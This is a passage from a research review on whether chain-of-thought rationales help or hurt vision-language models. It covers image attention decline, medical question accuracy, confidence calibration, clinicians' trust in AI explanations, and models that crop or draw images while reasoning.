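Zhang tried several ways to stop open models from relying on false sentences without retraining them. One method monitored the readout and rewrote any sentence that shifted the model away from its direct answer. It recovered most of the losses but also discarded most of the rescues, and was never reliably more accurate than answering directly. When asked to start by finding the shape whose outline is complete at the overlap, the models were on average 4.2 points less accurate than when they answered directly. Putting a similar instruction in the question itself lowered Molmo-7B-D's accuracy by 27 points, because the model tended to write that whichever shape the question asked about had a complete outline.

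Training worked better. Zhang gave Qwen3-VL-8B its own rationales about newly drawn scenes, with the conclusions removed, and trained it only on the answer letter. The correct letter always matched the image, even when the text contradicted the image. In one version, half of the 5,040 examples had their image swapped for one that didn't fit the relation stated in the text. In the other, every rationale kept its original image, so the text was wrong only where the model had made a mistake, about 13% of the time.

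| Measure | Before training | Own images only | Half with swapped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, mirrored photographs, text fixed | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Image effect, pasted objects, text fixed | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Change in accuracy with a rationale, main pool | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Follows the text when the image is grey, mirrored set | 100% | 95.9% | 57.1% |

Both versions learned to consult the image when given photographs, although they had trained only on drawings. The version with its own images still used the text when the image contained nothing, which is probably desirable. The other seems to have learned, in part, to distrust text in general. On held-back photographs, it also kept only 92.8% of the answers that the original model had got right both with and without a rationale, while the first version kept 96.2%. These results come from one small model, and its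 training included the same left-right question format as the mirrored photographs, so we don't yet know how widely the method works.

### What this means for reading a rationale

In most of the open models, the written relation is close to being a real cause of the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers agreed with the written relation 99.6% of the time when it was true and 94.8% of the time when it was false, and changing the relation changed the answer. Such a rationale meets Jia and colleagues' standards even when it describes the scene wrongly, so one would have to check the image to catch the error.

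It is hard to tell from a rationale that its answer is wrong. When writing a rationale changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer from right to wrong, 96% of the time the rationale cited the right evidence, the overlap, but misreported it. One partial check is to ask again with the options or objects in reverse order and see whether the answer changes. This caught 37% to 59% of the errors on the main pool, but only 18% to 35% on the held-back photographs. Having the model answer before it explains keeps the accuracy of a direct answer by design, but it doesn't make the explanation more trustworthy. When the answer is wrong, the explanation supports it 85% of the time, compared with 83% for an ordinary rationale.

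By contrast, a model that checks the image again can give a better answer than its text supports, so the text no longer explains the answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw a swapped image, it mentioned the correction in 8% of its replies on the hard set and 33% on the easier one. Zhang had asked for the option letter only, so these rates probably understate how often it would mention the correction if it were free to explain. In ordinary replies, without any swapping, the closed models' answers always agreed with the last relation they had written. But after a swap, a reader who saw only the earlier rationale and the new letter could not tell that the model had changed its answer because of the image.

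## Whether long rationales draw attention away from the image

In Zhang's open models, the image lost most of its influence once the model had written a sentence about it. Other researchers suspect a more gradual process, often called visual forgetting, in which a model attends less to the image as its rationale grows and so starts to misread it.

When a Transformer computes a new token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel. The larger a token's weight, the more it contributes to the new one. Because the total is fixed, *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) predicts that the image's share will shrink as the text gets longer, unless the model gives image tokens more weight relative to text tokens. Suppose a picture takes 1,000 tokens and the question 100. With equal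 weights, the image gets 91% of the attention at first, 71% after a rationale of 300 tokens, and 24% after one of 3,000.

The decline in attention to the image is well documented. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) measured it in eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text rose, as Jin and colleagues had also found. Whether this shift causes errors is still disputed.

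### Attention and use

A large attention weight on part of an image doesn't prove that the model uses that part. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), researchers scrambled the letters of a word in an image. In one early layer, the model gave that word 2.14 times as much attention, yet it still wrote the ordinary spelling. A small weight can be harmless if the model has already taken what it needs from the image.

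Intervention experiments are therefore more informative than attention plots. Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all the image tokens partway through the rationale, and accuracy fell very little, even where this removed up to 59% of the tokens in the prompt. The models may have already taken what they needed from the image, or they may have been ignoring an image that could have corrected them. Deleting the image can't show whether the models would have done better by using it more.

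Three other studies also intervene. One stops rationales early, shows the image again and retrains the model. Another strengthens the model's attention to part of the image, and the third blocks the model's access to the image at chosen moments.

### Stopping early and showing the image again

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested three open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They interrupted each rationale at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. As the rationales went on, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and began to fall. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual perception, it ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled most of the earlier gain.

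GPT-5 classified the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to misperception and 33% to faulty logic. Tian and colleagues report that early stopping could recover 32% of perception errors, but they counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier point. With dozens of stopping points and a few answer options, some of those right answers must be luck. Stopping at a single fixed point recovered only 4.5% to 8.8% of errors. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the test included only questions the model ended up getting wrong, and stopping early would also lose some answers that the rest of the rationale would have corrected.

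The more direct test was to show the image again. Tian and colleagues inserted either a smaller copy of the image at four roughly even points in the rationale or a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both sharply increased attention to the image. On four benchmarks, the extra images raised the average scores of two models by about 1.4 to 1.5 points. The sentence alone raised them by about 0.6, so some of the gain did not require showing the image again. The study did not test a grey or unrelated image, which would show how much of the remaining gain came from the picture and how much from the interruption.

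### Training a model to keep looking

Tian and colleagues then built a training method, VAPO, that tests the model's eyesight while it reasons:

1. GPT-5 sees each training image without its question and writes 20 short claims about it, half of them false. For a picture of a bus, one false claim is that many of its windows are shattered.
2. The model writes five rationales for each problem.
3. The software cuts each rationale at 20 random points, adds a claim, and has the model judge it with a yes or no.
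4. The model earns a bonus for correct judgments, but only if its final answer is right. Otherwise it could collect the bonus by writing almost nothing.

Later judgments in a rationale count more toward the perception score, which is the weighted share of correct judgments. A claim at position a in a rationale of length T has the weight exp(1.5 · a/T). For example, three claims placed 20%, 50% and 90% of the way through have weights of 1.35, 2.12 and 3.86. A model that misjudges only the last claim scores 0.47, compared with 0.82 if it misjudges only the first. The bonus is a tenth of the perception score.

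The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on six maths and logic benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. A fairer baseline is the same starting model trained on the same data by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the claims. That baseline averaged 51.5% over all ten benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for the model trained with the claims. In a smaller experiment, VAPO added 2.0 points, while using the same claims as extra training questions added only 0.3. VAPO also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which reached 68.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.9% with ordinary training.

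These results support the method more clearly than they support the forgetting hypothesis. Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding the model directly for attending to the image. That raised the average on six benchmarks from 51.6% to 51.8%, while rewarding correct judgments raised it to 56.0%. If low attention were the main problem, increasing attention should have helped more. They acknowledge that attention doesn't show whether a model uses visual features effectively.

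Their gains don't depend much on length either. Going from one claim per rationale to 20 added 4.8 points on questions where the trained model wrote fewer than 300 tokens, and 4.5 points where it wrote more. If the gains came from reducing forgetting over long texts, they should be largest where the model wrote the most.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims less accurately the later they were inserted in the rationale. Its accuracy approached the 50% expected from guessing, while the trained model stayed at about 90%. But the untrained model was not told to expect these interruptions, and a model in the middle of a calculation may handle any abrupt change of subject badly. Inserting simple claims that can be judged without the image would show whether the decline is specific to vision.

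Other training methods target attention more directly. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) rewards visual focus and raises the standard as the rationale proceeds. *Remember-R1* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning. Its model still attends less to the image over time, but the decline is smaller. In one example, the model without this training invents a blue sphere, counts it, and answers five. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that models that attended to the image mainly while giving the answer tended to do worse with rationales. It trains models to attend to the image throughout. These methods may well work, but each changes much besides attention, so better scores don't prove that attention was the cause.

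### Attention to the wrong part of the picture

A model might also attend to the image enough but focus on the wrong parts. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* after reading failures on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Most of the failed rationales described the picture correctly, often at length, but focused on parts irrelevant to the question.

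Their measure divides the average weight on image tokens in the relevant region by the average weight on all image tokens. A value of 3 means tokens in the relevant region get three times the average attention. They compared three prompts: one that asked for a direct answer, one that asked for reasoning, and one that guided the model to the relevant region. The reasoning prompt gave the lowest values and the region prompt the highest. Direct answers were more accurate than answers with a rationale, and correct answers had higher values than wrong ones.

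However, Peng and colleagues took these weights from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so they can't be an effect of a long rationale. At most, they show that asking for reasoning changes how the model processes the question. Visually-Guided Policy Optimization looked at attention during the rationale and found that attention to the image was sparse but fell on the right places when it peaked.

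Peng and colleagues correct the aim without any training:

1. For each head, they compute how strongly it attends to the image compared with all tokens (R), and how widely it spreads that attention over the picture (the entropy H). If pᵢ is the share of the head's image attention that goes to image token i, then H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
2. They keep heads with a high R and a low H/R, which look at the image a lot and at few places.
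3. They average these heads' attention into a map of the picture. Some heads pile weight onto uninformative spots, such as a corner, so they subtract a second map made from early heads that show mostly this background pattern.
4. They treat the image tokens above a threshold on the cleaned map as the relevant region.
5. While the model writes, they multiply the selected heads' weights on that region by 1 + γ and rescale so that the total is unchanged. If the region had 10% of a head's attention and γ were 1, it would now have 0.2/1.1, or 18%.

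The selected heads clearly matter. When the researchers stopped them from attending to the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 86.9% to 40.5% on TextVQA. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads made no difference. This is strong evidence that the model uses what those heads attend to, though strengthening them had much smaller effects:

| Accuracy, before → after re-weighting | HaloQuest | HallusionBench | MMStar |
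|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.8 → 54.5 | 55.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.9 → 59.0 | 53.4 → 55.4 | 49.8 → 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 74.0 | 54.2 → 55.9 | 48.5 → 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.2 → 68.1 | 68.6 → 69.4 | 66.1 → 67.1 |

Ten of the 12 scores rose, typically by about one point, and the 7.3-point gain on HaloQuest is an outlier. The paper doesn't compare these scores with scores for direct answers on the same benchmarks, so it isn't clear whether the method undoes the harm from reasoning or just helps a little in general.

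### Blocking the view at chosen moments

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked when a model needs the image. They set the attention weights from chosen tokens to the image to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured the drop in accuracy. The model kept everything it had computed before that point, so those tokens could still use image information it had already extracted but could not draw more from the image directly. Most of their tests used Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

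When the model answered directly, it needed the image only while reading the question. In one test with drawings, Osaka and colleagues blocked the question's access to the image from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy fell if the block began before about the 44th of the 64 layers, but not if it began later. Blocking the answer's access to the image did not lower accuracy as long as the question had access. Apparently the model extracts the image information it needs while reading the question, and the answer can use that information.

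In one set of tests, the model had to reason in up to 120 words about how many objects of one colour a drawing contained. Blocking the image from the start lowered its score by 24 to 28 points. Blocking it after 32 tokens lowered the score about two-thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. With photographs, the effect had faded by 32 tokens. The instruction to reason didn't cause the drop, because the score didn't fall when the model received that instruction but had to answer immediately. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) also found that removing the image tokens beyond a chosen layer harmed rationales more than one-token answers.

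The next tests suggest that content matters more than position in the text. In one task, the model first identifies which quarter of a drawing contains the only red triangle, then counts the blue objects in that quarter, which requires colours that its first answer didn't mention. Osaka and colleagues blocked the image either just before the model wrote the first of those colours or after it had written enough of them to settle the count. Blocking the image before lowered the score by 16.7 points, while blocking it after had no effect. Giving the model a written list of the objects and their colours also prevented the drop, but the same list without the colours did not, nor did unrelated text of the same length.

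They also replaced the model's stored image information with information from a drawing with a different count. Doing this before the colours were written moved answers toward the new drawing's count. Doing it afterwards had no visible effect, much as in Zhang's image swaps.

However, the model evidently retains some visual information that isn't in its text. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of a rationale with and without image access while the model read the question, then blocked the image for the rest. Blocking it lowered performance by 6 points if the model had access to the image while reading the question, and by 14 if it didn't.

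On this account, attention to the image often declines even when a model is working properly, because the model has already written down the information it needs and can work from that text. Errors arise when the text is wrong or leaves something out. However, the before-and-after result comes from one model and artificial drawings, and the "after" measurement is taken later in the text, when the answer may already be fixed. Finding no loss in performance also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using visual information, which may reach it by another route.

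### Why showing the image again helped in one study and not the other

Tian and colleagues gained about 1.5 points by showing the image again, while Zhang gained almost nothing. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Tian and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| When the image reappears | Four times during the rationale | Once, after it |
| Average length of the rationales | 265 to 291 tokens | About 50 to 220 tokens |
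| Questions | Maths, logic and general | Two-option spatial questions |
| Models | Reasoning models, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary models, 3 to 8 billion |
| Gain | About 1.5 points | 0 to 0.8 points |

The gap is only about a point, and Tian and colleagues give no margin of error for their result, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

Length is a weak explanation for the harm. The "prolonged" rationales in Tian and colleagues' study average fewer than 300 tokens, not much more than Zhang's longer ones. They were also shortest on MMStar and HallusionBench, where continuing to write did the most harm. *SPD-Faith Bench* found, in other models, that attention to the image fell more steeply on maths problems than on picture comparisons. If this fall caused the errors, we would expect the most harm in maths. However, maths problems may depend less on the image, so a loss of attention to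 it may matter less there.

Difficulty also partly explains the link between longer rationales and more errors. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), models wrote longer rationales and made more mistakes when they received fewer tokens for an image, presumably because they couldn't make out the scene.

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) provides better evidence that longer rationales hurt perception. On RealWorldQA, a test of spatial perception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.2% without a rationale, 65.9% with one, and 48.0% after repeatedly refining its rationale. Refining also lowered the scores of two larger Qwen2.5-VL models by about 20 points, but those of the newer Qwen3-VL models by only 1 to 6. However, asking a model to improve its answer may also lead it to abandon a correct one,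 so extra length isn't the only possible cause.

The type of question doesn't explain the difference well either. In Tian and colleagues' results, showing the image again added about 1.9 points on MMStar and HallusionBench and 0.9 on two maths benchmarks. Zhang's spatial questions depend even more on the image, so showing it again should have helped more, not less. The difference could come from the models, since reasoning models may have learned to revise what they have written, but neither study tested the other's models.

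Timing is the explanation that best fits what Osaka and colleagues found. Midway through a rationale, the model may still have facts to write down, and another look at the image can improve them. Once the rationale is finished, it already contains the relevant sentence, and the model mostly follows that sentence. *ReGround* (2026) adds that another look helps mainly when the model has correctly identified what it needs to check.

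One experiment could separate these explanations. It would give the same perception and inference questions to an ordinary model and to a reasoning model trained from it. The image would be shown again either just before or just after the model writes the observation that decides its answer. Neutral text inserted before that observation would vary how much text precedes it, from a few dozen tokens to several thousand, which none of these studies did. Control runs would replace the repeated image with a grey image or a plain request to look again.

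If length is the cause, padding alone should make the observation less accurate, and inserting the image should help more as the padding grows. If the written observation is the cause, inserting the image should help only before it, whatever the length. If a grey image helped just as much, that would suggest the benefit comes from the interruption. A difference between the two models on identical questions would suggest that training is the cause.

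## Medical images and misplaced confidence

If rationales do harm mainly by recording a wrong observation, they should do a lot of it where observations are hard to make. Medical scans are such a case. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared direct answers with rationales on five sets of medical questions. SLAKE and VQA-RAD use radiology images, Path-VQA uses pathology images, PMC-VQA uses figures from medical papers, and OmniMedVQA covers many kinds of scan. These are the averages over the five sets:

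| Model | Type | Direct answer | With a rationale | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B | Medical | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General, closed | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | General, open | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General, closed | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General, open | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
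| Grok 4 Fast | General, closed | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Accuracy fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. The two medical models lost the most, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely cause. But rationales helped Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks, including CV-Bench and BLINK, which mostly test perception. Something about the medical questions, besides their reliance on perception, seems to make rationales lower accuracy.

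Part of the loss may come from the prompts. The direct prompt asked for "a single word or phrase", while the chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer of any length. Some of the questions are open-ended, and a long correct answer might not match the expected phrase. Hulu-Med's drop of 24 points on SLAKE looks too large to come only from misreading the images. But answer length should matter much less on OmniMedVQA, which is multiple choice, and all seven models also did worse there with chain-of-thought, by 0.7 to 18.7 points.

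### How a misreading spreads

Wu and colleagues divide the process into three stages. The model encodes the image, describes it in words, then reasons from those words. They place the main weakness in the second stage.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung, and a model is asked what explains the patient's cough. If the model answers directly, even weak evidence of the shadow can shift its answer toward pneumonia. If it writes a rationale, it has to describe the lungs first, and it may write that they are clear, without recording any doubt. Since answers tend to follow the written text, as Zhang found with simple shapes, the shadow may then have no further influence. The model goes on to rule out pneumonia, consider asthma and arrive at a viral infection. Each of these steps is medically reasonable if the lungs really are clear, so a doctor who reads only the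 rationale will find little wrong with it.

To test whether rationales depend more on clear vision, Wu and colleagues gradually blurred the OmniMedVQA images. Accuracy fell much faster with rationales than with direct answers, and it also fell further with rationales when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They call the steadiness of the direct answers "pseudo-robustness", since a model can often guess from the question alone. Such guesses may also explain some of the direct answers' lead on real images. The black-image result is ambiguous because an honest refusal would count as a wrong answer, as it did in Kancheti and colleagues' first grey-image test.

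### Pointing to the finding and describing it

Wu and colleagues then tried two ways to fix the second stage without retraining the models. One added the coordinates of a box around the relevant region to the prompt, and the other added an expert-level model's description of the image. They tested both on SLAKE, the only one of the five datasets that comes with boxes. Each cell gives the accuracy of direct answers, then the accuracy with a rationale.

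| Model | No help | Description only | Box and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 → 66.16 | 82.00 → 81.24 | 84.35 → 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 → 68.71 | 82.00 → 80.02 | 85.11 → 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 → 75.77 | 82.37 → 78.51 | 85.57 → 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 → 63.24 | 87.56 → 71.82 | 88.50 → 77.85 |

The box alone raised accuracy with rationales by 7 points for InternVL3 and Lingshu and by 9 for Hulu-Med, but these models were still less accurate with rationales than when they answered directly with the same box. With both kinds of help, rationales and direct answers were effectively tied in three of the four models. The paper describes this as reversing the result, but rationales led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

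The loss disappeared in three models even though the questions stayed the same, which suggests that the models had more trouble seeing the images than reasoning about them. I put less weight on the paper's further claim that better grounding reactivates the models' reasoning. If it did, rationales should have outperformed direct answers once the models had good information, and they didn't. Perhaps SLAKE's questions need little inference. A good description may also contain the answer, so the model only has to repeat it, and direct answers from the two general models also rose by 11 to 12 points.

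Hulu-Med remained almost 11 points behind even with both kinds of help, so perception alone can't explain the gap. Rationales can also spoil answers to medical questions that have no image. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly chose colchicine for acute gout when it answered directly. When it wrote a rationale, it again identified colchicine as the treatment, but then strayed into side effects irrelevant to the question.

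Both interventions also supply information that a user may not have. Someone must find an abnormality before drawing a box around it, and an accurate description is most of what the user wants from a reading of the scan. Wu and colleagues suggest taking such cues from referral notes, existing reports or simple localization tools. That could work for a follow-up question, but on a first reading there is no report yet. Wrong boxes and descriptions severely lowered the accuracy of answers given with rationales, and a mistaken referral note might well do the same.

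### What a confidence score should do

A doctor could tolerate some wrong answers if the model indicated which ones to doubt. Models can produce confidence scores for this purpose, and the scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and calibrated in the second. Weighted by group size, the average gap is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points, which researchers report as an expected calibration error of 0.12.

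Confidence scores help people decide which answers to check only if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested mainly this second property. They used four open vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, plus a reasoning version of one of them. None of the four question sets was medical. Their main measure is 1 if the score puts every right answer above every wrong one, 0 if it orders them no better than chance, and negative if it does worse than chance. They applied it to three kinds of score:

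- **Token-based scores** use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. The simplest is the probability of the whole answer. Perplexity and entropy are variants.
- **Self-reported confidence** comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct and measuring the probability of "yes".
- **Consistency** is the share of ten separately generated answers that agree with the most common one.

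The table shows how well each score ordered Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, first without a rationale and then with one. Accuracy is for single answers.

| Question set | Accuracy | Answer probability | Self-reported confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual maths) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
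| OK-VQA (pictures plus knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Oxford Pets (naming the breed) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

The answer's probability became a much poorer guide to correctness on all four sets, even the two where rationales made the model more accurate. Perplexity and entropy also became poorer guides. For the reasoning version of the model, answer probability was almost useless on MathVista, at 0.01, although accuracy had risen to 80.3%.

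Calibration followed a similar pattern. Answer probability became less well calibrated in 13 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with InternVL3-9B's calibration error on MathVista rising from 0.047 to 0.200. Consistency became better calibrated in all 16.

Welch and colleagues therefore recommend consistency, which they describe as robust. That description fits three of the four datasets. On the pet photographs, consistency became worse at ranking the answers in every model they tested, and its score halved for Qwen3-VL-8B. Naming a breed depends almost entirely on looking, so it is probably the closest of the four tasks to reading a scan. A model that makes the same mistake each time it looks at an image will score high on consistency even though its answer is wrong.

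### Agreement with its own text

Welch and colleagues attribute the inflated probabilities to "implicit answer conditioning". If the rationale has concluded that an object is 3 inches long, "3" is by far the most likely next word, even if that is wrong. The probability then mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the rationale. In the paper's example, the correct length was 2 inches, and the model was wrong with and without a rationale but much more confident with one.

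Let s(a | x) be the model's confidence in answer a to question x, and s(a | x, r) its confidence after rationale r. The rationale raises confidence by

Δs = s(a | x, r) − s(a | x)

If reasoning justified the model's confidence, Δs should be larger for right answers than for wrong ones. On MathVista, confidence rose at almost the same rate for both.

Length doesn't explain the rise, because longer rationales went with lower confidence. Confidence did vary with how often the rationale mentioned the answer, even among wrong answers. To test the effect of these mentions directly, the researchers masked every mention of the model's answer in 3,900 OK-VQA rationales that contained it, then measured the answer's probability again. The probability's ordering score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without any rationale. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

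On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. This is not very surprising, because the answer is still easy to infer when the 4 is removed from "12 ÷ 3 = 4".

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found the same problem in a test of whether models report things that aren't in the picture. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, uncertainty about the answer scored 0.899 at detecting these errors in the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B, but 0.492 in the reasoning version. Uncertainty measured within the rationale did somewhat better, at 0.647.

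A convincing rationale and a high probability do not give a clinician two separate reasons to trust a diagnosis, because both may follow from something the model wrote early on, such as that the lungs were clear. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't help. When Welch and colleagues did this on 200 MathVista questions, the model became almost certain after one more round but no more accurate. Repeated answers are informative only if each comes from a new conversation.

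### What doctors do with a written explanation

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Studies disagree on whether adding a rationale makes doctors more or less likely to follow wrong advice.

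In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, judged chest X-rays with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some advice came with a written explanation, some with a heat map of the relevant region, some with both and some with neither. Participants liked the written explanations best. But when the advice was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map. The worst case was wrong advice with a mostly correct written explanation, which participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with than wrong advice with no explanation. The explanations were short and written by the model after it chose its diagnosis, so they were not rationales in the strict sense.

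Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result when they tested actual rationales in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a rationale were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

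The paper's figures give little support to its conclusion that rationales help doctors notice and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists repeated the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with a rationale and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it wrote a rationale, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. On the cases where the advice was equally good in every format, rationales had no significant effect. The study does show that these radiologists, who had almost 14 years of experience on average, were not misled more often by a rationale than by a bare diagnosis.

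A study of lay people points the same way, although its authors read it differently. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge answers to hard science problems, half of them wrong. They conclude that rationales persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures show more acceptance of right answers and no change for wrong ones:

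| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full rationale | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With 25 people per group, most of these differences could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who found a rationale helpful accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement with the AI from 77% to about 81%, even though participants knew that it lacked a crucial piece of information.

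The evidence gives doctors no good reason to trust an answer more because it comes with a rationale, though it doesn't show that rationales reliably mislead them. Comparing each statement about the scan with the scan itself is a useful check, but it requires someone who can read the scan. Showing a confidence score doesn't fully prevent misplaced trust. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores next to a model's labels for blood cells and still agreed with 12 of 30 wrong labels.

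An accuracy rating from other models may work better. In the randomized trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Those who also saw a rating averaged over three models from different families reasoned significantly better. They were also told ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

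## Rationales that crop, zoom or draw

A reader checking a verbal rationale against a scan has to find the part of the scan that each sentence describes. Some models make this easier by including images in the rationale. Partway through, they crop, enlarge, mark or draw a picture and use the result as new input. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, with making this "thinking with images" popular.

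### One cycle

Suppose a model is asked the colour of a cart that takes up 64 by 64 pixels of a 7,680 by 4,320 street photograph. At one token per block of 28 by 28 pixels, the photograph would need about 42,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues' model accepts at most 10,240, so the software shrinks the picture to about half its width and height. The cart then covers little more than one token.

1. The model reads the shrunken picture and writes that the cart is probably near the lower left corner.
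2. It requests a crop by writing the coordinates of a box.
3. Ordinary software cuts that box out of the original file. If the box is 640 pixels wide and high, the cart covers about five tokens, or more if the software enlarges the crop.
4. The vision encoder turns the crop into tokens, which join the context after the text so far.
5. The model describes the crop, then either answers or requests another one.

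Tian and colleagues and Zhang showed models the same image again, which added no detail. A crop from the original file can add detail, which matters most when the target is tiny. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about crowded scenes. In nearly all of them, the target fills no more than 1% of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16.3% correctly from the whole image and 56.0% when it could crop. More cropping isn't always better, though. GPT-5.4 made 11 crops per question, three times as many as Gemini, and answered only 31.2% correctly.

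Besides cropping, the survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) covers tools that turn parts of a picture into text and tools that draw aids to reasoning. *AgentVista* (2026) found that cropping was the most frequent image operation in all four models it examined. On that benchmark's realistic tasks, image tools alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy only from 18.2% to 20.1%, while adding web search brought it to 27.3%.

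### Drawing each step

A model can also draw new pictures. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*. They trained Anole-7B, an open model that can produce both images and text, on puzzles on small grids. The model is given the grid and a list of moves. After each move, it draws the grid with the player in the new position, then reads that drawing before handling the next move.

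They compared this with two other versions of the same model, one trained to answer directly and one trained to write out the layout and positions as coordinates:

| How the model answers | Maze | Carrying a printer to a table | Crossing a frozen lake with holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| After a written rationale | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| After drawing each step | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

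Written rationales did slightly better than drawn ones where the layout was easy to describe. On the lake task, they did worse than no rationale, and 90.8% of their errors came from wrong coordinates for the holes. Accuracy with written rationales fell from 94.0% on a 3 × 3 lake to 39.1% on a 6 × 6 one, as one would expect if each extra hole is another position to get wrong. Accuracy with drawn rationales stayed above 83% at every size.

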